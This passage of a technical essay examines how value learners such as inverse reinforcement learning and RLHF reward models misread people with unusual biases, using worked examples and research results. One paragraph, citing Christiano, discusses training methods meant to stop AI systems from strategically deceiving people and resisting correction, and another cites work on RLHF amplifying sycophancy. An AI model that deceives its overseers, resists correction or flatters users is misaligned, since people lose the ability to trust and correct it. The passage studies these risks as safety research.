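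The assumption that consistent choices reveal preferences also fails, as they note, when people make the same mistake under every frame. This seriously limits a learner that relies on shared errors, because the more uniformly an error affects choices across both circumstances and people, the more it looks like a shared preference.

### Is there a rational self beneath the errors?

Many behavioral economists treat departures from standard rationality as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. They reject the idea that people have an inner agent with stable, context-independent preferences that economists could uncover.

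The objection is weak for the gambler's fallacy, because to correct that error we only have to imagine the same woman with a true belief about coins. The objection is much stronger in Beth's case. We could give her a perfect memory, flawless arithmetic and complete information, and she might still name 70 in June and 100 in January. If so, removing her errors of reasoning does not uncover a single value for the good, and a learner that reports one has added an assumption of its own.

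A learner can use the reward function in a decomposition without believing in an inner agent, because the function does not have to correspond to anything in Beth's head. But the learner still needs a reason to say that one reward function describes her values and another that fits equally well does not. *The Econ within or the Econ above* looks for that reason in structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than in procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. Beth's corrected preferences would then be a coherent version of the attitudes she already has. This avoids positing an inner agent, but coherence only requires Beth to change one of her two answers, and she would be equally coherent at 70 in both months or at 100 in both.

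### Errors as sensible shortcuts

A theory of why people err might show which regularities are errors without anyone having to judge each one. The idea that many biases are sensible shortcuts is known as resource rationality, and Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman described it in 2015. Of all the procedures h that a person could use to make a decision, the theory predicts that she will use the one that maximizes

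$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid h] - c(h)$$

where the first term is the reward she can expect from deciding that way and c(h) is the cost of the thinking involved.

Suppose a woman buys insurance after reading only the first page of each policy. Reading everything would take 12 units of effort and get her a policy worth 8 units more on average. Skimming is then the best procedure, even though it sometimes leads her to buy the wrong policy. But if she cares a great deal about full coverage, the better policy might be worth 20 units more to her, and she should read everything. She skims in both cases, so the learner can't infer whether this is a sensible shortcut or a harmful habit without information about how much she cares about coverage.

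The theory can help predict how a person with given values and limits will behave, but it needs a goal to start from. Researchers can supply one by asking what the shortcuts evolved to do, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that people do not share evolution's goals. A strong appetite for sugar may have helped our ancestors survive and have children, but a helper can't conclude from this that someone on a diet wants dessert. Researchers can use the person's own goals instead, but only if they already know them.

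### Disagreement about what is rational

People also disagree about which choices are rational. The best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 proposed two pairs of gambles. We can describe each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets, in which the prize depends on the ticket drawn.

| Gamble | 89 of the tickets | 10 of the tickets | The last ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
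| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C. According to a principle defended by the statistician Leonard Savage, they are making a mistake. The 89 tickets pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they should not affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Someone who prefers A and D might answer that A guarantees her a million dollars, and that she would never forgive herself for losing it by choosing B. If avoiding that regret matters to her, her choices may not be a mistake.

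Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem. Some participants changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig as evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. A learner that relied on people to identify their own mistakes could therefore get different answers depending on how they were questioned.

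Culture seems to matter too. In 1984, the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. She attributed this to different cultural conceptions of the person rather than to differences in knowledge or reasoning. Her study is only indirect evidence about judgments of error, because it was about explanations of behavior in general. But explanations affect those judgments. An observer who attributes the student's missed deadline to laziness will probably see more error in it than one who thinks she put her family first.

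Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any division of behavior into values and errors contains information about whoever made it, including their culture, personality and even how the question was presented to them. A team of programmers in one country could build a learner that divides behavior much as they would without ever noticing that they had made a choice.

### Is agreement on the clear cases enough?

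Still, people agree about a great deal, which gives some support to Armstrong and Mindermann's hope that a few normative assumptions will be enough. Perhaps a learner could correct only the errors that almost everyone recognizes.

Some evidence suggests that people would welcome this. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants first said which standard principles of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with payments that encouraged careful answers. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that conflicted with those principles. Many wanted to follow the principles and revised their choices to fit. This approach lets people judge for themselves what counts as a mistake, which is more attractive than leaving it to an economist or a programmer.

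But a principle can show that someone has made a mistake without showing which choice to change. Someone who prefers A and D can satisfy Savage's principle by switching from A to B or from D to C. Even if she accepts the principle, she may be more ambitious than her choice of A suggests or more cautious than her choice of D suggests. A learner could find out which through questions like those Nielsen and Rehbeck put to their subjects, but not from the principle and her original choices alone.

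Errors are clearest when someone is wrong about a fact. The visitor who looks the wrong way and the gambler who thinks tails is due would both want to know the truth before acting. So would the student, if she believed her essay would take two evenings when it would actually take five. To correct such errors, a learner needs little more than a way to find out what people believe and the assumption that they want to act on true beliefs. Knowledge of common human errors could be very useful here because it indicates which false beliefs to look for.

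It is much less clear whether loss aversion and the extra weight on the present are errors. Suppose a woman refuses to risk losing a concert ticket for an equal chance of winning a dinner that she likes slightly more. She may be exaggerating how bad the loss would be, or the loss may really hurt her twice as much as an equal gain would please her. Even if a learner could measure her loss aversion perfectly, people would disagree about whether to correct for it. Unfortunately, loss aversion and the extra weight on the present are among the regularities that psychologists have measured most carefully.

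A cautious helper could act only when every reasonable interpretation supports the same choice. It would arrange Beth's exchange at 60 units, decline it at 110, and leave the decision to her at 85. But it would still have to choose when to ask her, because she will accept if it asks for a binding answer in January and refuse if it waits until June.

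## What happens to a person the prior does not cover?

A helper that acts only when every reasonable interpretation supports the same choice can still fail someone whose error lies outside the range it considers. Like the woman in the first delayed-good example, Dora will give up at most 70 units now for a good that arrives next month. Most people's b, the weight they give to later things, is about 0.7, but Dora's is 0.35. If we again treat any b below 1 as an error, the good is worth 200 units to her (70/0.35), but a learner using b = 0.7 infers that it is worth 100.

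If the exchange costs 130 units, a helper relying on that estimate will decline it, expecting to save Dora 30 units, and she will miss a gain of 70. Dora would have declined it too, so nothing she does will reveal the mistake.

More observations, each with the same random error of 10 units, only make the learner more confident. After 10,000 of them, its standard error for the value of the good is about 0.14 units, but its estimate is still 100, which is 700 standard errors from the truth.

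This can happen even if the learner's prior is accurate. Suppose 2 percent of people have Dora's b, the rest have a b of 0.7, and the learner's prior on b matches these proportions. With the log-uniform prior on v, choices of this kind never change those odds, so the learner will still give Dora's true b a probability of 2 percent however long it watches her.

Average accuracy hardly reflects her problem:

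| The learner assumes | Error for a typical person | Error for Dora | Average if 2% are like Dora |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 (no bias) | 30 | 130 | 32 |
| b = 0.7 | 0 | 100 | 2 |

Correcting for the common bias removes 94 percent of the average error but only 23 percent of Dora's. People like her add 2 units to the average error, although each has an error of 100.

### Errors that look like different values

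The learner cannot notice its mistake about Dora because a typical person who valued the good at 100 would make exactly the same choices. In general, let p and R be a person's true planner and reward function. Her behavior cannot reveal the misfit if

$$p'(R') = p(R)$$

for some planner p′ and reward function R′ that the learner considers plausible. If there is no such pair, no typical person with plausible values would behave as she does, and the learner can at least notice that something is wrong.

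Suppose the learner also finds out that Dora would give up 200 units to have the good today. If b must lie between 0.6 and 0.8, her offer of 70 for delivery next month implies that she values the good at no more than 116.7, which conflicts with her giving up 200. But the conflict disappears if the good could be worth 200 to her today and only 100 next month. Whether the learner can detect a misfit therefore depends on the limits it places on her values as well as on her errors. A learner that accepts any reward function can always explain her choices with one that rewards exactly those choices.

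The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe a harder case. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behavior in a wide range of circumstances. People who reject that theory do so because of what they know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find such a person's true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations.

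A learner can also be wrong about what someone can do or remember. In another of their examples, a person keeps forgetting her passwords, and the learner infers that she intends to reset them. By the same reasoning, if a learner does not know that a man cannot climb stairs, it may infer that he likes the longer route with the ramp.

Including the right error in the model does not always solve the problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to buy a gym membership. It costs 1 unit, exercising costs 16, and the benefits are worth 30. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing the reward at the next step by 2 and the one after that by 3. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth

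$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. If she foresees this, she will not buy the membership.

Suppose another woman values the benefits at only 10. She would not buy the membership either, and she would go home if somebody gave her one. Apart from random slips, the two women behave identically in every state. Without discounting, the first woman would gain 13 units from the full plan and the second woman would lose 7. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount non-exponentially, IRL generally cannot infer enough about their rewards to identify the best policy.

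### Misfits that a learner can miss

A learner may treat behavior that its model explains badly as noise. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman with nine days to write a paper. Writing it lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly each day. A rational person would therefore write it on the first day or never, but she waits until the last day.

One learner assumed that she was rational apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the work would cost. When she finished on the ninth day, it inferred that all her choices had been very noisy, and its estimate of the reward returned close to its starting value. A second learner, which also considered hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring. The first learner would have misjudged the student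 who handed in nothing more badly, because she never did anything that would have lowered that probability.

Testing a learner's predictions may not expose the problem. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring work predicts 99 percent of her actions correctly. One that infers her goal but gets a few details of her plan wrong could easily score lower. If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the first learner would predict that she would ignore it.

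A Boltzmann learner that gives each of a language model's answers a single score also can't always reproduce people's comparisons of those answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of methods for learning from such comparisons, notes that some people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can produce that cycle, so the learner uses the scores that fit the comparisons most closely.

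As with uneven attention, the fitted scores can favor the wrong answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with votes on four answers, split into two groups. The first group loses three of the four comparisons between groups but wins the fourth with 98 percent of the votes. A weighted average of the log odds favors the first group, but that group has the lower average fitted score.

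Pooling people's votes can hide unusual people. Suppose that in one town, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another town, all six possible rankings are equally common. If each person votes on one pair, every comparison in both towns splits evenly, so the learner cannot tell that the first town has two opposed groups. Full rankings would reveal the difference, because nobody in the first town puts B first. The review cites a general proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

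### When a small error in the model becomes a large one

No learner will have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads it to infer nearly correct values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give two answers in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure a model's error as its KL divergence from the person's true policy. The divergence is zero when the model assigns the right probabilities to the person's actions, and it grows as the model's predictions get worse.

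When actions vary continuously, as when someone turns a steering wheel, a very small error in the learner's model of a person can make the inferred values badly wrong. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose policy is as close as we like to the model, in every state and for every reward function, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible.

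The proof changes the person's policy only in tiny intervals around the actions that the learner saw. In one example, a parameter θ between 0 and 1 determines which actions are best, with a high θ favoring actions near 1. The learner sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is about 1. In fact, θ is close to 0, and the person has a bias that makes her vastly overvalue a tiny region around 1. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice. This seems right, because no known human bias singles out the actions in a particular dataset.

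Their second answer is more encouraging, but it needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. If this holds for both the true policy π* and the model π̃, with a constant c that measures how strongly it holds, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big]$$

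The model's error in the states the person visits limits the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters, so a better model gives a tighter limit on the mistake about her values. The condition for this limit can fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The error on the right side of the bound is the model's error given the person's true values, θ*. Given Dora's true value of 200 for the good, the model predicts that she would give up as many as 140 units, but she gives up only 70, so the bound allows for a large mistake. The learner does not have her true values, though. At its estimate of 100, the model predicts her choices perfectly, so the learner cannot use the bound to detect that she is an exception.

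Hong and colleagues also bound the model's error when a person is more short-sighted than the learner assumes. If A is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and the true and assumed discount rates are γ* and γ̃, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2A\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*\rvert$$

One of their gridworlds has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98. For a person whose own discount rate is 0.95, this limit is 900. Since the reward parameter in that experiment could only lie between 1 and 4, its squared error could not exceed 9. We would therefore learn nothing new from the two bounds together unless c were above 200.

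The experiments are better evidence than these bounds. In the gridworlds, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as simulated people became more short-sighted or more overconfident about controlling their movements. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner estimated where they were trying to land more accurately as its model came closer to how they played.

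However, the researchers combined all ten players into one policy before running this test. The test shows that a better model of the group improves inferences about the group's goal, but a player with an unusual style could have been badly misread without changing the result much. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

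### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in a learner's model of a person leave its conclusions intact. They count the conclusions as intact if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order. Their definition also requires that people never do anything impossible under the learner's model, so it covers only mismatches that behavior cannot reveal.

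| The learner assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People choose optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if people choose the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β only |
| People maximize reward plus a bonus for varied choices | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

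The Boltzmann model can thus be quite inaccurate and still meet the weaker standard. If writing is best for the student and she writes on three evenings out of five, the learner can find her best policy even if her lapses do not follow the Boltzmann formula. But if she watches television on four evenings out of five, her most common choice is not her best one, and the guarantee no longer applies. It does not apply to Dora either, since she usually refuses exchanges at prices between 70 and 200 that would benefit her. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes these theorems as showing that a wrong model almost always leads to a wrong reward function. This summary is too strong for a learner that only needs the best policy.

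Skalse and Abate also consider a learner that knows which reward functions are likely. Suppose the true reward function is in the likely set with probability 1 − δ. If the learner looks for an answer in that set first and its model is robust there, it will be right with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.02, the guarantee is 98 percent, but the learner could still be wrong about the same 2 percent of people every time. The theorem is about unusual values, but a similar guarantee based on a prior over errors would have the same weakness.

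In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far apart two reward functions are. They first remove differences that do not affect how the functions rank policies, such as those from scale or potential shaping. The remaining distance runs from 0, when the functions rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5, the functions, as vectors, are 60 degrees apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if a learner is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about where actions lead, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference.

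To see how this can happen, suppose that the learner uses a discount rate of 0.95 and the student's is 0.9. At the learner's rate, the Φ points that potential shaping gives her for entering the library cancel out, so the learner regards reward functions with any Φ as equivalent. At her rate, each move leaves a remainder of

$$(0.95 - 0.9)\,\Phi(s')$$

If Φ is 20 for the library, the remainder is 1 unit. If Φ is 20,000, the remainder is 1,000 units, which could outweigh everything she cares about. Her behavior gives the learner no reason to prefer one Φ to the other.

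A learner that assumes sensible limits on what people value would not choose the second function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, if the set still includes the true one. Their measure can also make trivial mistakes look serious. Someone who picks tea over coffee 50.1 percent of the time barely prefers tea, and a tiny error in the model could reverse the inferred preference. Because the measure ignores scale, that reversal counts as much as reversing a person's strongest preference.

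These results answer a different question from those of Hong and colleagues, with which they seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which rules out the freedom to choose Φ. They also measure error by the distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two functions can be far apart on this measure yet rank policies identically, or very close yet rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's own guarantees must hold for every reward function in the set, so one extreme example can invalidate them.

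Neither set of theorems shows how often a learner would seriously misjudge real people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models sometimes caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. That supports modeling common biases better, but it gives less reason for optimism about people whose biases the improved model still leaves out.

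*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes these distinctions more precise by separating two ways a model can be wrong. In statistical misspecification, the learner's functions are not flexible enough to represent the person's behavior. In behavioral misspecification, the person does not make decisions the way the learner assumes. The inferred reward is still well defined, but it may not be the person's own. Dora's 100 units are an example of behavioral misspecification, and a more powerful network would find the same wrong number.

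*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to learners that choose which environments to observe people in. A wrong noise level still only rescales the inferred rewards. The paper also proves that the error stays limited if a reward function close to the true one explains the person's behavior under the learner's model. The value that explains Dora's behavior is 100 units away from the true one, so this result does little to limit the error in her case.

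### Do reward models serve some people less well?

Most of the direct evidence concerns people with unusual values and comes from reward models for language models. Developers usually train a reward model on everyone's votes together. According to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), this is like assuming a single user with the population's average preferences.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) reports on one user whose preferences matched the majority vote only 33 percent of the time. A reward model trained on all users' pooled data failed to capture this user's preferences. A separate model trained only on the user's own data did capture them, and methods that adapt a shared model to each person captured them only in part.

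*PAFO* (2026) finds a similar pattern across users. On one benchmark, the accuracy of several personalized reward models depended strongly on how well the training data represented a user's preferences. On another, the models were substantially less accurate for minority styles than for majority ones. Personalization that relies on other people's data to fill gaps can therefore still leave users with uncommon preferences at a disadvantage.

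But the disadvantage is not inevitable. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts users into groups of very different sizes. Its accuracy was 65.2 percent with every group weighted equally and 65.3 percent with every sample weighted equally, so the larger groups had almost no advantage. Still, a group average, like a population average, can hide poor accuracy for one person.

General agreement between people can also make a reward model look better at understanding individuals than it is. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models with no information about the user chose the right answer 70 to 75 percent of the time, because individual wishes overlap with common preferences such as clarity. A model given the user's criteria scored about 98 to 99 percent, so most of the first models' errors came from missing information specific to the person.

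*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tried to predict individual annotators' judgments from a few examples of their earlier ones. Its predictions were right 49 percent of the time for harmlessness and 53 percent for helpfulness. The majority view of three annotators matched an individual's judgment in 80 and 77 percent of cases, respectively. This comparison favors the majority, because the individual was one of the three and at least two had to agree for the case to count. Still, a developer who wanted high average accuracy would have done better to use the majority view, although it by definition mispredicts anyone who disagrees with it.

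There is much less evidence about people with unusual errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the inferred reward. A common solution gives each annotator a separate β that stays the same in every context. This can represent someone who is more careless than others, but not Dora, whose choices may be perfectly consistent.

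*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers errors that annotators might make because they are distressed. It argues that these errors can persist even in a large dataset if working conditions affect many annotators in the same way. The trained language model could then reproduce the distortion for everyone who uses it. The argument relies on a mathematical model with illustrative numbers, not on measurements. It also concerns the harm that unusual errors do to other users rather than to the people who make them.

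Tests of personalization would have trouble measuring that second harm. They count a prediction as correct when it matches what the person chose, so someone who often misreads answers looks the same as someone with unusual tastes. A model that adapts successfully to a person may be learning that person's mistakes. It could predict all of Dora's choices about the delayed good, score as well for her as for anyone else, and still estimate the good at half its worth to her.

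## Can one learner serve both typical and atypical people?

Suppose a learner is right about nearly everyone but infers that Dora values what she wants half as much as she really does. The learner succeeds if it only has to work for most humans. It fails if it has to work for every human who exists or could exist, or for every logically possible planner.

### Whom must the learner succeed for?

No learner can succeed for every logically possible planner. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behavior is compatible with any values, so whatever the learner infers about someone, there could be a person who behaves the same way but wants the opposite.

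Christiano argues for demanding more than success in typical conditions, though he is writing about a different danger. In *My research methodology* (2021), he looks for training methods that would never lead an AI system to strategically deceive people and resist correction. He thinks of a method, tries to tell a plausible story in which it fails, and rejects the method if he can. Thinking of one such story is often easier than finding out how a method behaves in practice. A method that survives also has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. Christiano put the chance of finding such a method at 25 to 50 percent, and thought that failing to find one would at least identify the hard cases.

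This procedure is easy to apply to a learner of values. Dora is a failure story that nothing we know about people rules out, which is enough to show that a learner can fail. Measuring how often it fails would take a large study. The procedure could also protect people whom programmers never studied, such as the many loss-tolerant Americans whom researchers overlooked by studying students.

But Christiano's reasons for optimism do not apply well to inferring Dora's values. He compared strategic deception to malicious software that records what someone types, a failure so far from what programmers intend that careful design should prevent it. He wrote that if someone asked him for a bridge that would stand even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?" Inferring Dora's values seems closer to the bridge problem, because the obstacle is missing evidence, which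 careful design cannot supply.

Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, but when every method seems to fail, he is willing to add an explicit assumption about the world and drop the stories that violate it. Advocates of a population prior can do the same by assuming that the learner will deal only with humans. This is a fair reply to the theorem, because we have no reason to think that any human consistently seeks the worst outcome. But the assumption must include people with unusual errors if it is to cover all humans and not just typical ones. Those people include the two with amygdala damage who showed little loss aversion, and anyone whom an injury or a drug might change in a similar way.

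Once the assumption covers unusual humans, a helper may not be able to serve them all by observing ordinary behavior alone. Suppose Ella has the usual b of 0.7 and the good is worth 100 units to her. She and Dora will both give up at most 70. If a helper can get the good for 130, Dora would gain 70 and Ella would lose 30. A helper that knows only these choices has to treat the two women alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

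A helper can succeed for most people, but if 2 percent of people are like Dora, it will fail about 160 million people worldwide. A helper that misjudged everyone 2 percent of the time would have the same success rate but spread its mistakes far more evenly.

### Wider priors

The simplest way to include Dora is to widen the prior. If b can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1, a limit of 70 units means the good is worth anywhere from 70 to 233. That range contains Dora's 200, but it makes the estimate for Ella much less precise. Her range was 87.5 to 116.7 when b had to lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

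A helper that acts only when it is sure someone will benefit becomes useless with this prior. It would arrange the exchange only at prices below 70, which both women would accept without its help, and would be sure the exchange was a bad idea only at prices above 233, which both would refuse anyway.

Robots that move among people face a similar trade-off. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues point out in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) that a robot may hardly be able to move if it allows for too many of the places a person might go. They therefore accepted a 1 percent chance of collision in their demonstration with a small drone.

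A helper could also accept some risk by weighting each possibility by its probability. If it assigns a probability of 2 percent to Dora's b of 0.35 and the rest to the usual 0.7, the good's expected worth is 102 units, and the helper still declines to buy it at 130. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* makes the same point more generally. A machine that has used all available evidence and still has several candidate reward functions will maximize their average, which is itself a single reward function and can be wrong.

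A wider prior does not help Dora while her ordinary choices hide the misfit, but it lets the learner use other evidence to correct its estimate. If the learner gives her b zero probability, nothing it observes can change that. If the learner gives her b a 2 percent probability at the start, evidence that is 100 times as likely to come from someone like Dora as from someone like Ella raises that probability to about 67 percent.

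### Mixtures of types

The learner can include unusual people with less loss of precision if it divides the population into types, as Bruhin and colleagues did with attitudes to risk. For a person who has made choices d₁, d₂ and so on, the probability that she belongs to type k is

$$P(k \mid d_1, \dots, d_n) \propto P(k) \prod_{j} P(d_j \mid k)$$

if her choices are independent once we know her type. Dora's ordinary choices are equally likely under both types, so they leave her own type at 2 percent. Choices between sums of money at different dates could separate the types, because the learner can assume it knows what the money is worth.

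Suppose each such choice points to the right type 95 percent of the time. After one choice that points to Dora's type, the probability that she is that type is 28 percent and the good's expected worth is 128, so the helper would still decline at a price of 130. After two, the probability is 88 percent and the expected worth is 188, so the helper would arrange the exchange. Ella needs no such choices, because the helper is right about her from the start. The learner therefore needs more evidence to treat people of rare types correctly than it needs for people of common types.

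A mixture fails people who belong to none of its types, since it assigns them to the closest one. It can also do worse than a single model when there is little data about each person. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a dataset in which 1,287 people rated answers from language models, in about six conversations each. PAL, an existing method that describes each user as a blend of prototypes, correctly predicted people's preferred answers 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent for one model trained on everybody. Cai and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting, because a few conversations are not enough to place a user reliably.

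### Minimizing the worst error

Learners usually minimize average error, which falls only slightly when they get rare people right. Minimax learning instead minimizes the largest error for any person. The table shows how much each person loses, compared with the best decision for her, when the helper can get the good for 130.

| The helper | Loss to Ella | Loss to Dora | Average if 2% are like Dora |
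|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Arranges the exchange | 30 | 0 | 29.4 |

A minimax helper would arrange the exchange for everyone, because the largest loss would then be 30 instead of 70. In a group of a hundred, two people would be better off by 70 units each and the other 98 worse off by 30 each. If the helper instead arranged the exchange at random 70 percent of the time, each woman's expected loss would be 21, but the average loss would also be 21.

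The outcome depends heavily on the most extreme person the learner allows for. With Dora as the extreme, a minimax helper that does not randomize arranges the exchange at any price below 150. If b could be as low as 0.1, the good could be worth 700, and the helper would pay almost 400 for something worth 100 to nearly everyone. Minimax can change the decision in Dora's favor even when her misfit is undetectable, but it does so without learning anything about her and makes typical people overpay.

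Cai and colleagues tested a milder version. Their method builds each user's reward model from two shared functions. It learns starting weights for these functions, which it can adjust to a new user from a few examples. During training, it gives more weight to users whose preferences it predicts badly. The table shows the method's accuracy for people not in the training data.

| Version | All new users | Worst-predicted tenth |
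|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on badly predicted users | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Equal weight | 64.5% | 37.2% |

The gain for the worst-served tenth of users is smaller than the usual variation between runs. Focusing on the hardest tenth of users in each training batch, instead of the hardest half, lowered overall accuracy and did not help the worst-served users.

An accuracy of 38 percent is worse than guessing, but it could be due to chance rather than the model misunderstanding a particular group. If each user had ten test items and the model's true accuracy were 65 percent for everybody, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37 percent. Users can also be hard to predict because they answer carelessly, in which case giving them extra weight teaches the model little. A method like this would also give Dora no extra weight, because the learner already predicts her choices perfectly.

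### Noticing that the model does not fit

A learner might at least notice when it does not understand someone and become more cautious. Fisac and colleagues did this for a drone that had to avoid a walking person. The drone assumed that she would head for a known goal and choose her steps by the Boltzmann formula. They treated β as a measure of how well this model explained her movements instead of how rational she was, and had the drone update its belief about β after each step u from position x:

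$$P_{\text{new}}(\beta) \propto P(u \mid x, \beta)\,P_{\text{old}}(\beta)$$

If she walked straight to her goal, the drone assigned more probability to high values of β and predicted a narrow path. If she stepped around spilled coffee missing from the drone's model, it assigned more probability to low values and its predictions spread out, so it kept its distance. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this work.

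Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the idea to goals. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot inferred β together with the person's goal, and β came out low for every goal it considered if none explained the movement well. When people steered the cup away from a laptop, which was one of the robot's possible goals, it inferred that goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. Its confidence was low when they steered the cup away from their own bodies, because that was not one of its possible goals.

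In another arrangement, the method failed because some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well away from the laptop. From such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Misfit detection doesn't help Dora either, because the wrong explanation fits her choices perfectly.

It can also raise false alarms. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favored lowering it immediately. As a result, a single demonstration gave no clear answer even though the robot was already considering the right goal, while all twelve demonstrations together gave a clear one.

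Even a correct alarm does not show what the person wants. In another experiment, 12 people pushed the robot arm to correct its path. When they corrected something that the robot's model left out, a robot that estimated β made significantly smaller mistakes than one that treated every correction as reliable, because it largely ignored corrections that did not fit its model. This prevents harm, but a learner that responded to atypical people this way would stop learning from them.

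### Measuring each person's errors

To tell Dora from Ella, a learner needs evidence on which they differ. One way to get it is to give each person a short set of tasks with known goals and measure her errors before interpreting her other choices. Bobu and colleagues did something similar for a whole group, without calibrating the robot to each person. They told people what to aim for, so they knew which corrections the robot's model could explain, and used the results to set what counted as a low β.

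Suppose Dora's choices about money show a b of 0.35. If b has the same spread for money and goods and averages 0.7 for both, the best linear estimates of her b for goods are as follows.

| Correlation between tasks | Estimate of Dora's b | Implied worth of the good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 167 |

All three are closer to the true 200 than the original estimate of 100. At a price of 130, a helper using them would make the right decision for Dora if the correlation were above about 0.46. Calibration can therefore help even when the misfit doesn't show in ordinary behavior, but many of the correlations researchers have found between tasks are below 0.46.

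It also takes time, because the learner has to test for each bias separately. It does not help someone whose unusual error is not among those tested.

### Asking the right questions

A learner could save time by asking only about whatever it is most unsure of. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from an ambiguity much like Dora's. Suppose a person guides a robot arm past a laptop, sometimes close to it and sometimes far away. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been busy keeping a coffee cup upright. In their model, the probability of a path τ is

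$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where φᵢ measures one feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much she cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention she pays to it. Her demonstrations reveal only the product βᵢ·θᵢ.

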